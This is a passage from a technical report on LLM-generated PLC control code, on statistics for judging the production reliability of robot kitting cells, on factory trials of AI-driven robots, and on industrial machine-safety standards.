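To catch a faulty verifier early, a person should measure 20 accepted pipes a day with the gauge. If the verifier had a fault like the earlier one, where 12 of every 92 accepted pipes were bad, the daily sample would contain at least one bad pipe about 94 percent of the time. Even if all 20 are good, the verifier could still be wrong about a few percent of the pipes it accepts.

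## Generating the control software of the plant

A robot that presses every pipe fully into place still can't run a kitting cell alone. A programmable logic controller (PLC) has to control the equipment that brings an empty tray, holds it still while the robot fills it, and sends it on to the assembly line. Language models can now write PLC programs, but their mistakes often come from the way a PLC runs its code.

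### A program that runs a hundred times a second

A PLC repeats its program for as long as the machine is on, for example every 10 milliseconds, whereas an ordinary program ends when its work is done. In each repetition, called a scan, the PLC reads all its inputs, runs the program once from top to bottom, and then writes all its outputs.

A PLC program can't pause to wait for a gate to open. It has to check the gate on every scan, and it needs variables, timers and counters that keep their values between scans to track which step it has reached. If two lines set the same output in one scan, only the later one takes effect, because the PLC writes the outputs at the end of the scan.

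Those outputs switch motors and valves, which take time to respond. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises a lift. If the gripper is slower than usual, the lift goes up without the part, even though the program gave every command in the right order.

New code must also use the plant's existing signal names, send the signals that other programs expect, and respect the interlocks. An interlock blocks an action under certain conditions. For example, it can stop a conveyor belt from pushing a tray against a closed gate.

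### Two lines that close a gate on a tray

Structured Text is a standard PLC language that looks like Pascal. If trays arrive one at a time, two lines seem to be enough for the kitting cell's conveyor and gate:

```
OpenGate := TrayAtGate AND KitComplete;
RunBelt  := GateIsOpen OR NOT TrayAtGate;
```

`TrayAtGate` comes from a sensor, `KitComplete` from the robot, and `GateIsOpen` from a switch on the gate. The first line opens the gate when a full tray is waiting. The second stops the belt while a tray stands at a closed gate. The program compiles, but this is what it does:

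| Moment | TrayAtGate | KitComplete | GateIsOpen | OpenGate | RunBelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is filling the tray | on | off | off | off | off |
| The kit is complete | on | on | off | on | off |
| The gate is fully open | on | on | on | on | on |
| The tray has moved off the sensor | off | on | on | **off** | on |

In the last row, the gate closes on the tray while the belt keeps pushing it. If the belt runs at 25 centimetres a second and the tray clears the sensor after 5 centimetres, this happens 0.2 seconds after the belt starts.

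The program needs to remember that it is releasing a tray:

```
IF TrayAtGate AND KitComplete THEN
    Releasing := TRUE;
ELSIF TrayPastGate THEN
    Releasing := FALSE;
END_IF;
OpenGate := Releasing;
RunBelt  := GateIsOpen OR NOT TrayAtGate;
```

`TrayPastGate` is a second sensor, a tray's length beyond the gate. The corrected program still depends on the robot switching `KitComplete` off before the next tray arrives. Otherwise the gate will release that tray empty. A model given only these lines cannot determine whether the robot switches `KitComplete` off in time.

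### Why compiling isn't enough

Each manufacturer has its own version of Structured Text. A timer written for a Siemens controller won't compile on one from Mitsubishi Electric, according to Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025), in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*. They built an assistant for Mitsubishi controllers that looks up the relevant function blocks and rules before it writes code. In a test with 100 requests, GPT-5's code compiled 87 percent of the time with this lookup and 56 percent without it.

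A much smaller model, which the team had fine-tuned to run on a laptop, reached a compile rate of 86 percent with the lookup, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4.1. But it often wrote incoherent logic and used functions incorrectly, and users preferred GPT-4.1. The compile rate mainly measures whether a model has learned the manufacturer's dialect. One of the three authors works for Mitsubishi Electric, but the results are not very favorable to the product.

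### From a plant description to a diagram

Large process plants, such as refineries, start from a control narrative, a prose document of five to more than 500 pages that describes how the plant should behave. Engineers translate it into function block diagrams, in which boxes stand for sensors, valves and controllers, and lines carry signals between them. Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, present a system from ABB, a maker of control systems, that automates most of this translation:

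1. The software divides the narrative into sections and extracts the text.
2. A language model selects the block types that the section needs and identifies the control strategy, such as keeping two flows in a fixed ratio.
3. Separate prompts create the blocks, connect them, set their parameters, and add interlocks and alarms. A final prompt checks that the result is complete.
4. Ordinary software turns the result into a diagram.
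5. An engineer reviews and tests the diagram before loading it onto a controller.

In one example, a reactor may receive acid only while it is between 20 and 90 percent full. The model set the level sensor's alarms to these two values and connected them so that the inflow valves close when the level is too high.

The team tested the system on 65 sections of narratives for ten plants, including a refinery, a paper mill, a steelworks and a wastewater plant. Customers' documents are confidential, so a language model wrote the narratives from textbooks and plant drawings, and engineers checked them. GPT-5 identified the right strategy in every section, made 98.6 percent of the required connections, and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly.

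The connection score covers only the connections in the control strategy. It leaves out the and/or/not logic around them, which makes up most of the interlocks, because that logic can be written correctly in many ways. Koziolek and colleagues also left out step-by-step sequences and didn't test the diagrams on a simulated plant. Since a kitting cell's PLC program is mostly interlocks and sequences, the 98.6 percent is weak evidence for this kind of work.

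The estimated labour saving of 94 to 96 percent also needs correcting, because it excludes the time engineers spend reviewing the diagrams. Koziolek and colleagues estimated that reviewing a section's diagram takes a median of 42.8 minutes and assumed that drawing it by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes. With Spec2Control, they allowed 5 minutes for fixing errors. They left the review out of both totals because an engineer has to do it either way. With the review included, the work falls from between 128 and 171 minutes to 48, a saving of 63 to 72 percent. That would still be a large gain, but all these times are estimates.

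### Reading the project, testing the code and voiding old results

SemaPLC, a system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, writes code for existing projects and runs it before accepting it. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe a cycle that would look like this in the kitting cell:

1. The agent reads the project's variables and function blocks, and finds out how the PLC starts each program. It then writes only the requested part, such as the gate control.
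2. It compares the code with the requirement, using a checklist from the developers. Does every output get a value? Does a fault take priority over normal operation?
3. A compiler builds the whole project.
4. The agent loads a test copy into PLC software that executes it, forces inputs to chosen values, and compares the outputs with those the requirement demands.
5. If a check fails, the agent edits the code. Any edit voids the results of all earlier checks, including those that seem unrelated.

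The harness, not the agent, determines when the work is finished. It accepts the code only if the tool logs show that the current version has passed every required check. Any edit therefore voids all earlier passes. Repeating the checks takes time, but nobody has to predict what an edit might affect. After two unsuccessful repairs for the same check, the harness reports the task as incomplete.

One refinery task required a setting of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed, with the sensor fault taking priority. The first program SemaPLC wrote compiled but used the same setting for both cases. The agent found the faulty line after it forced the low-flow signal on and the output was 2,500 instead of 500. The program from an older system, Agents4PLC, also compiled, but a later line replaced the fault setting with 500 whenever the flow was also low.

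### How much the checks add

Tu and colleagues first tested SemaPLC on 117 stand-alone programs from the Agents4PLC benchmark. A separate tool checked each program against formal properties, such as "the pump never runs while the tank is empty". Across seven language models, SemaPLC passed an average of 72.6 percent of the tasks and the Agents4PLC system 63.9 percent. The same models in SemaPLC's basic agent loop, without its tools and PLC knowledge, passed 55.3 percent.

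A program passes if the tool confirms at least 80 percent of the task's properties. Tasks have about five properties on average, so a program can often pass with one unconfirmed, possibly the interlock. But the tool also counts a property as failed when it can't determine whether the property holds, so some correct programs fail.

PLC engineers who audited the benchmark found defects in the answer checks for 43 of the 117 tasks, and the team eventually revised 53. The revisions fixed wrong constants, contradictions, and properties that any program would satisfy. All the systems in this comparison were tested on the corrected version, but scores on the original are less reliable.

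The second test used 65 tasks adapted from Spec2Control's plant narratives. In each task, the new code had to work inside an existing project. The dynamic score measures how many of the program's outputs, excluding alarms, match those of a hidden reference program while both run. A program scores 80 if four of five outputs match throughout a scenario, and 0 if it doesn't run. SemaPLC averaged 52.2, while the best of the older systems, described in *AutoPLC* (2024), averaged 31.4.

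SemaPLC's lead over older systems depends heavily on the language model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SemaPLC scored 54.1 and the best older system 28.3. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, the scores were 65.4 and 63.6. SemaPLC's checks are therefore most valuable to companies that use a weaker model, perhaps because they want to keep their code on their own computers. KUKA runs DeepSeek models in-house for this reason.

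Tu and colleagues also added the checks one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 65 project tasks:

| Checks in use | Projects that compiled | Dynamic score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Checklist | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Checklist and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Checklist, compiler and forced inputs | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

Running the code with forced inputs barely changed how many projects compiled but added 10.4 points to the dynamic score. Some of that gain came from getting compiled programs to run at all. Even with every check in use, 24.4 percent of the compared outputs had wrong values, mostly in scenarios that pushed a measurement beyond its limit, when correct control matters most.

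### An independent test in a simulated plant

Kim and colleagues, from a Korean university and an automation company, tested SemaPLC and three older systems on tasks much closer to a kitting cell, such as gripping, moving and handing over parts. Their simulator calculates how the equipment responds to each scan's outputs and feeds new sensor values back to the program. There are 100 tasks, each with several starting positions or response times, which makes 473 cases. All the systems used GPT-5.5:

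| System | Cases completed |
|---|---|
| AutoPLC | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, one attempt | 61.1% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% |

None of the four differed from GPT-5.5 alone by more than chance could explain. On a subset of 18 tasks, SemaPLC used a median of 524,000 tokens per task, compared with 11,500 for the single attempt. Programs that had passed SemaPLC's own checks completed 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety rule in 81.

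The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tu and colleagues also found only a small lead with GPT-5.5, and the Korean tasks included no existing project to read, so they didn't test one of SemaPLC's main strengths. Kim and colleagues had to adapt all four systems to their simulator, which may have lowered some of their scores. Still, anyone with access to a strong model should compare it with such a system on their own projects before paying for the extra checks.

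Agents4PLC is especially hard to judge. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) cites its published results with GPT-4o as 68 percent on easy tasks and 42.3 percent on medium ones. *AutoPLC* couldn't reproduce these results because Agents4PLC's developers hadn't released enough detail, and Kim and colleagues had to rebuild the system from its paper.

GPT-5.5 alone solved 84 percent of the easy and medium cases but only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. A kitting cell with one robot and one conveyor is probably one of the easier cases. Adding a second robot that takes trays from the same belt would bring it closer to the hard cases.

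### Commercial assistants

Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R offer chat assistants that write PLC code. Kersting and Benndorf, of the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, list the Siemens product as able to write, compile and deploy code, but they say that these products lack controlled evaluation datasets. Koziolek and colleagues at ABB, which competes with Siemens and so isn't neutral, similarly said in 2025 that nobody had systematically tested such tools on large process-control projects.

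KUKA has built SemaPLC into its engineering software, iiQWorks. Tu and colleagues say that reports from several internal projects show an average cut of 45 percent in PLC development time. This is the companies' own figure, and they don't explain how the projects measured the time or what they compared it with. It is enough to justify a trial, but not to use in a budget. A manufacturer could give two engineers ten old change requests each, half with the assistant and half without, and record the time until the code works on the machine, so that debugging is included.

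Kersting and Benndorf built an assistant and demonstrated it on a machine that sorts coloured discs. They gave it the signal list, the variable names and the existing programs, but still had to explain where the discs were stored, which way the belt ran and in what order the actuators stood along it. A kitting team will probably have to write a similar description of its cell. The engineer triggers every compilation and confirms every transfer to the PLC. Kersting and Benndorf haven't yet measured how well the assistant works.

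### What a passed check proves

The two-line gate program is a good test of the different checks, because each could miss the mistake:

| Check | What a pass establishes | When it finds the gate mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The code is valid for this controller | Never |
| Model checking | A stated property holds for every input sequence in the model | If someone states that the gate must stay open until the tray has passed |
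| Running with forced inputs | These inputs produced the right outputs | If the test switches `TrayAtGate` off after the gate opens |
| Simulating the plant | The job works with the modelled equipment | If the simulated sensor switches off as the tray moves |

A model checker translates the program into a mathematical model and searches all the states the program can reach. It either proves a property or produces a sequence of inputs that violates it. For the two-line program, it would prove that the gate never opens before the kit is complete, but the gate would still close on the tray.

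The property can also contain the same misunderstanding as the program. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor reported when the receiver had the part. Agents4PLC treated this signal as confirmation that the receiver was ready. It wrote a program that waited for the signal before releasing the part, and properties that required the same. The program passed the formal check, but the gripper never released the part. Someone who hasn't seen the code, preferably the engineer who knows the sensors, should therefore write the properties.

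Model checking also has practical limits. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the formal check for Agents4PLC timed out on 69 of 100 tasks. Tu and colleagues' verification tool couldn't prove or disprove any of the 174 properties for programs with a common type of timer. That tool relies on PLCverif, and *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) proposes a successor to it. The kitting cell would need a timer to raise an alarm if the gate hadn't opened after two seconds, so for now an engineer should also test the alarm by running the program.

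Running tests can check timers, but only in the situations tested. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) used a language model to reconstruct 47 PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Of these, 43 matched the recording exactly over 4,000 scans. On inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, however, agreement averaged 83 percent, and for one pulse generator it fell from 100 to 13 percent. The errors were mostly in branches the recording never reached. For 31 of the imperfect programs, adding one recording of rare behaviour raised agreement on new inputs of this kind from 80 to 98 percent. Tests for the kitting cell should therefore include a jammed gate, a sensor that stays on, and a robot that withdraws its signal halfway through.

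A simulation finds mistakes that depend on how the equipment reacts, such as the gripper that waits forever. But a simulated tray jams only if somebody has modelled jamming. Kim and colleagues' simulator leaves out contact forces and bending, and they haven't compared its responses with real machines.

The kitting cell's conveyor program is short enough to go through all of these checks. An engineer could prove the interlocks correct, simulate the sequence with a slow gate and late signals, and then run the real conveyor with empty trays while the robot stands still. The emergency stop and the guard-door logic are safety functions and shouldn't be in code the agent can edit.

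## Judging whether a system is reliable enough for production

Suppose the conveyor has passed its test with empty trays, the robot has started to fill them, and the first hour goes well. A production manager must then decide whether the assembly line can depend on the cell. Robot developers usually publish a success rate, but the manager also needs to know how long each cycle takes, how often someone has to help, and what a failure costs.

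### What a production manager measures

| Measure | How to count it in the kitting cell |
|---|---|
| Success per cycle | Share of trays that leave the robot with every part correct and in place |
| Cycle time | Seconds from one finished tray to the next, including the robot's own retries |
| Interventions per hour | Every time a person touches, resets, restarts or remotely steers the robot |
| Time to recover | Minutes from a stop to the next normal cycle |
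| Damaged parts | Scrapped parts per thousand handled |
| Changeover time | Hours from the last tray of the old product until the new one passes its test |

At one tray a minute, an eight-hour shift has 480 cycles. A success rate of 96 percent then means about 19 failures per shift, or one every 25 minutes. If a person completes the failed tray while restarting the robot, the output is

trays per shift = 480 / (1 + failure rate × minutes to recover)

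| Success per tray | Time to recover | Stops per shift | Trays per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3 minutes | 17 | 429 |
| 96% | 30 seconds | 19 | 471 |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 4 | 417 |
| 99.9% | 15 minutes | 0.5 | 473 |

A robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time but needs a technician for 15 minutes after each failure delivers fewer trays than one that succeeds 96 percent of the time and that any worker can restart in three minutes. The second robot loses about seven seconds per tray on average to these stops. To supply a line that uses one tray a minute, it would have to fill each tray in about 53 seconds, and the cell would need a few full trays in reserve to keep the line supplied during stops.

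All of this assumes that the cell detects its failures. If the final check catches 95 percent of them, about one bad tray per shift still reaches the line. That tray may well cost more than the other 18 failures together, because a worker discovers the missing screw while a car is waiting.

### Whole jobs and repeated attempts

If a job has ten independent steps and each succeeds 96 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 66 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰). For the whole job to reach 96 percent, each step would have to succeed about 99.6 percent of the time. Real failures often share a cause, such as a dirty camera, and then several occur in the same tray, so fewer trays fail than this calculation suggests.

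The 99 percent success rate in ENPIRE allowed for up to eight retries. If attempts were independent, a policy could reach that rate with a 44 percent chance of success each time:

1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ = 0.99

One pipe in ten would then need at least five attempts, or at least 40 seconds at eight seconds each. Xiao and colleagues point out that their retries are not independent, because the policy has seen the previous failure and can react to it. They argue, correctly, that recovery matters in real use, but readers cannot work out the first-attempt success rate from the 99 percent figure.

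### How many successes are enough

Fifty successes in a row sound convincing. If the true success rate is p, however, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out values of p for which that chance is below 5 percent, which leaves a lower limit of

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, the limit is 94 percent. A robot that fails once in 17 cycles could plausibly produce such a run.

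| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one tray a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 49 | 49 minutes |
| 99% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 50 hours |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 4,740 trials. Pooling trials from different tasks doesn't reduce the number needed for each task. RL-100, a system that combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning, completed 1,000 of 1,000 test episodes, but these covered eight tasks. With 125 episodes per task, the results would support a success rate of about 97.6 percent for any one task.

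The calculation also requires the team to fix the number of trials in advance. ENPIRE's agents kept going until they had 50 successes in a row. A robot with a true success rate of 94 percent has a 4.5 percent chance of doing that in any one series. If it had 20 starts, beginning again after each failure, the chance would be about 60 percent.

### An hour without resets

Most research tests begin each attempt with a carefully arranged scene. In production, a container the robot has nudged stays out of place for the next tray. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from the company Tommoro Robotics, reports that models trained on separate attempts could score well on single trials but then deteriorate rapidly when repeating the task.

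Tommoro therefore tests its model for an hour at a time. It counts completed tasks per hour and the mean time between interventions, which is the running time divided by the number of interventions. An operator's emergency stop counts as an intervention, and so does any cycle that exceeds its time limit. These are the results for a humanoid robot doing logistics work:

| Model | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success |
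|---|---|---|---|
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |
| π0.5 | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |

Habilis-β performed far better than π0.5, but it still needed about 26 interventions in the hour, one for nearly every failed task. At that rate, it would need around 210 in an eight-hour shift, so someone would have to stay beside the robot throughout.

The mean time between interventions can also mislead when robots work at different speeds. In Tommoro's simulated test, it rose only from 30.5 seconds with π0.5 to 39.2 seconds with Habilis-β, although the number of tasks completed per intervention rose from about one to six. Habilis-β worked faster, so it attempted more tasks in the same time. A manager comparing two robots should also look at tasks completed per intervention.

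### Evidence from factories

Companies have published much less about factories than about laboratories, and nearly all the figures are their own:

| Deployment | Task | Duration and robots | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apptronik and Google DeepMind at Mercedes-Benz | Metal supports from containers into trays | Not reported | 96% success | Not reported |
| Figure AI at BMW | Three sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture | 1,250 hours; one robot as of April 2025 | 90,000 parts loaded | Goal of no interventions, actual number not reported |
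| Siemens in Erlangen | Accessory bag into a cardboard package | Three test runs of 30 bags; one station with two arms | Below expectations | Bag removed after every attempt |
| Skild AI at Foxconn in Houston | Work on server assembly lines | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The Mercedes-Benz trial is the closest to the kitting cell. According to Infobae, the humanoid, Apollo 2, filled gaps in the trays on its own. The published accounts don't specify what the 96 percent refers to. At one six-part tray a minute, a 96 percent success rate per tray would mean 19 bad trays per shift, while the same rate per part would mean 104, because only 78 percent of trays would be complete (0.96⁶). If the figure includes trays that the robot corrected itself, its first-attempt rate was lower. A buyer should ask Google DeepMind what the figure measures before comparing it with others.

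Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that closing the remaining 4 percent gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. Going from 96 to 99.9 percent means removing 39 of every 40 failures. Carolina Parada, who leads the robotics team, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do many things. The trial followed a few weeks of additional training, so it seems to have favoured accuracy. Results for the previous version, in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, show how far a general result can fall below a specialised one. With five-fingered hands, Apollo tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32 percent.

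The humanoid maker Figure AI's work at BMW has the longest published record, and outside reporting has checked its early months. In February 2025 Figure's head, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of its robots was already performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited task at the South Carolina plant, and that until March it had only practised outside production hours.

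The totals that Figure AI later published fit that more modest description. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports 1,250 hours of runtime and 90,000 parts. The hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, roughly what one robot would accumulate in six months of weekdays. At three parts per cycle, the parts make 30,000 cycles, or an average of one every 150 seconds of runtime, while BMW's process required a cycle of 84 seconds. Waiting for the line could explain the difference, but the totals don't show that the robot kept up.

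Figure AI also set a goal of more than 99 percent correct cycles per shift and no interventions. A ten-hour shift has about 429 cycles of 84 seconds, so the robot could misload up to four times and would have to fix each mistake itself. The company logged the interventions but has published only its goals, not the results. It reports that the forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot, so better software won't prevent every stop.

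BMW went on to a second project, which suggests that the company found the results encouraging. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes the new job, which is effectively kitting. The successor robot, Figure 03, takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order the line needs. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* presents this as a first demonstration and gives no performance figures.

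The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites a higher rate for another robot model, DYNA-1, which reportedly succeeded 99.4 percent of the time over more than 24 hours of autonomous commercial work. At one cycle a minute, that would be about three failures per eight-hour shift. According to the review, companies report such figures under conditions they define themselves, and nobody has independently replicated them.

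### What went wrong at Siemens

The most informative account is *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial that fell short. The team fine-tuned π0.5 for a single job at a Siemens factory in Germany. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag holding a manual and a cable from a pile and tuck it into a package so that the lid would close flat.

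After practising in a laboratory, the team spent about two weeks in the factory and collected 2,535 demonstrations there, more than 20 times the 120 planned for the kitting cell. The team began with easy piles and required 70 percent success before making the task harder. It also added lamps to control the light and fixtures to hold the box and bin in place, so even this flexible robot depended on conventional engineering.

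In the final test, the robot had one minute per bag. In 65 percent of the failed attempts, some of the contents stayed on top of the product. The robot picked up several bags at once in 23 percent, failed to insert the bag fully in 15 percent and gripped it badly in another 15 percent. Some attempts had more than one error. Zhu and colleagues don't state the overall success rate, but the failure percentages fit 13 failures in each of the two hardest runs. With 30 bags per run, the success rate would be roughly 57 percent.

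Many of the failures occurred because the cameras had a poor view of the bag, which more training on the same images would hardly fix. The team also gave up shaking the bag to settle its contents, as a person would, because operators couldn't demonstrate the movement consistently and the model has no memory for repetitive motions. A benchmark would not reveal the badly placed camera or the lid that won't close. Zhu and colleagues conclude that production requirements for speed, quality and safe operation can expose weaknesses in policies that look strong in the laboratory.

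### Compared with conventional automation

A conventional robot is still hard to outperform when the product and the positions of its parts stay the same. BMW calls humanoids a complement to its existing automation. In the Spartanburg cell, for example, the humanoid placed the sheet metal on a fixture and ordinary six-axis robots welded it.

Figure AI describes its new sequencing job as infeasible for fixed automation or a six-axis arm. This is true of pulling a heavy cart down the line, but not of picking unsorted parts. KittingBot picked such parts in 2018, although its engineers had to write rules for each kind of part.

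Lower reliability can therefore be worth accepting if the product changes often. Take a conventional cell that delivers 473 trays per shift but stands idle for ten shifts whenever engineers adapt it to a new product. A learned cell delivers 429 and needs one shift. (The changeover times are invented, and the outputs come from the earlier table.) If the product changes every N shifts, the two produce the same amount when

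473 × (N − 10) = 429 × (N − 1)

which gives an N of just under 100. At two shifts a day, that is about ten weeks. A manufacturer that changes its kits every month would get more trays from the learned cell, and one that changes them once a year would get more from the conventional one.

The learned cell also takes about 50 minutes of someone's time per shift, compared with seven for the conventional cell. This is acceptable if a worker is already nearby and failures are easy to see and correct. It is hard to justify if a dropped part is expensive or a stop halts the whole line. Where people fill the trays today, the manager should also measure how often they make mistakes, since the robot only has to make fewer mistakes than they do.

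### An acceptance test for the kitting cell

Suppose the manager wants at least 99 percent of trays to be right without help. The buyer and the supplier could agree on this test (the limits are illustrative):

1. Define success in writing. The tray holds the right support, the pipe and four screws, all undamaged and the right way up, within 60 seconds and without exceeding 30 newtons. Any human help counts as a failure, including remote control.
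2. Freeze the models, programs, prompts and camera settings. If the supplier runs a model on its own servers, the contract should prevent it from changing during the test.
3. Run three normal shifts, or 1,440 trays, on different days and with parts from several deliveries. Let the containers run down to the last part. Accept at most seven failures.
4. Test the cell under changed conditions.
5. Have the plant's own staff add a new support variant. The changeover ends only when the robot has filled 300 trays with it and made at most four mistakes.

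Seven failures in 1,440 trays support a true success rate of at least 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. A robot with a true rate of 99.5 percent would still fail this test about 43 percent of the time, so a robot has to be clearly better than the requirement to pass reliably. Testing on different days and deliveries matters because results from one batch of clean pipes are weak evidence of how the robot will handle the next, oily batch.

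For the changed conditions, the team could use these tests:

| Change | Number of tests | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Known parts from a supplier not used in development | 300 trays | At most four failures |
| An unfamiliar support mixed in with the others | 50 supports | None ends up in a tray |
| One lamp off, then direct sunlight on the containers | 300 trays each | At most four failures each |
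| Containers moved by 5 centimetres | 300 trays | At most four failures |
| Network connection lost during a movement | 20 interruptions | The arm stops, and a worker restarts it within three minutes |
| Wrong or missing parts placed in trays by hand | 300 trays | The final check rejects every one |

The network test matters especially for a model such as Gemini Robotics 2.5, which UA.News reports runs on cloud servers. The last test doesn't need the robot, so a person can prepare the faulty trays in advance. Rejecting all 300 trays would show that the check catches at least 99 percent of these faults.

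After each update to a model, program, prompt or camera, the robot should repeat a five-hour test in which it fills 300 trays with at most four failures. A robot that still succeeds on 99.5 percent of trays would pass about 98 percent of the time, and one that had dropped to 96 percent would pass less than 1 percent of the time. A smaller drop is harder to detect, as a robot at 98 percent would still pass more than a quarter of the time. If the model's weights have changed, the robot should repeat the full three shifts and the tests under changed conditions. The manager should also keep counting failures in normal production, where a fall from 99.5 to 98 percent would raise the number from two or three per shift to nearly ten.

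## Limiting what a robot can physically do

A kitting robot that barely meets a 99 percent requirement gets about five trays wrong per shift. Most of those mistakes waste a screw or a minute of somebody's time, but the same policy could also swing the arm into a worker who is refilling a container. Industrial safety therefore relies on separate safety functions that stop the machine, or limit its speed, force and reach, whatever the policy commands.

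### Stops and limits outside the policy

A safety function is a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. In the kitting cell, one safety function stops the arm when somebody opens the door in the fence. A switch signals a safety controller, which keeps the motors from following any positions the policy may still send. Another safety function stops the arm if its speed exceeds a fixed limit. Both work the same way whether the command comes from a taught waypoint, an agent's program or a VLA.

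Standards grade the reliability of these functions in performance levels (PL), from a to e. At PL d, the usual requirement for robots, a function may fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. Engineers can reach and document this level with components with known failure rates, two channels that check each other, and regular self-tests. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a large neural network. By the same statistics as in the acceptance test, a team would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show it by testing, or 340 years with one robot.

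IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the ISO robotics committee, lists the levels that designers start from:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops every hazardous function when a person presses the button | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops the robot when a guard or sensor detects a person | PL d |
| Enabling switch | Stops the robot when a technician inside the cell lets go of it | PL d |
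| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres a second | PL d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level, presumably because it backs up the other functions and works only if somebody reaches the button. A designer can choose different levels after a more thorough risk assessment.

### Finding the hazards

Engineers choose safety functions through a risk assessment, which follows the general machinery standard ISO 12100. They describe how people will use the machine and how they might foreseeably misuse it, identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe an injury would be. If a risk is too high, they change the design first, then add guards and safety functions, and leave warnings for whatever remains. For the kitting cell, part of the result might look like this:

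| Hazard | Change to the design | Safety function |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a worker refilling a container | Workers refill containers from outside the fence | Opening the door stops the arm |
| The arm reaches over the fence | The arm stands further from the fence | A limit on the space the arm may enter |
| The robot starts while a technician is inside | The reset button is outside, with a view of the whole cell | Closing the door doesn't restart the robot |
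| The gripper traps a finger during set-up | Rounded gripper fingers and a weaker gripper motor | Reduced speed and an enabling switch |
| A support falls when the power fails | A spring keeps the gripper closed | None |

The assessment assumes that the arm may move anywhere it can reach, at any speed its limits allow, so it doesn't depend on how often the policy makes a mistake.

### How close a person may come

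A fence takes up floor space and keeps people out while the robot is working. An alternative is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot slows down early enough to stop before it reaches anyone. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a standard version of the rule as their baseline. Rearranged to give the distance at which the robot must start to stop, it is

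S = v_h·(T + v_r/a) + v_r·T + v_r²/(2a) + C

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T is the time between detecting the person and starting to brake, a is the robot's deceleration, and C is a margin for measurement errors and unexpected movements.

Parma and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 25 centimetres. If the kitting arm moves at 1 metre a second, it needs 0.4 seconds to brake, and the four parts of the distance are:

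- 0.88 metres that the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes (1.6 × 0.55);
- 0.15 metres that the arm travels before it starts to brake;
- 0.20 metres of braking distance;
- 0.25 metres of margin.

The total is 1.48 metres, measured from the nearest moving part, including a pipe that sticks out of the gripper. A slower arm can work closer to people:

| Speed of the arm | Distance needed |
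|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.94 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.87 m |

A real installation needs the measured stopping time of that arm with its heaviest part.

Reaction time has a large effect on the distance. If the robot relied on a vision-language model that took one second to notice a person, the distance at 1 metre a second would rise from 1.48 to 3.69 metres. Hansen and Xu report that the model Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when somebody was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. This is useful as an additional precaution, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the same ability in an earlier generation, says that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The distance calculation therefore has to use the reaction time of a certified sensor.

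### What ISO 10218 requires

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025). Part 2 is for the integrator who builds the robot into a working cell. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 editions with those of 2011.

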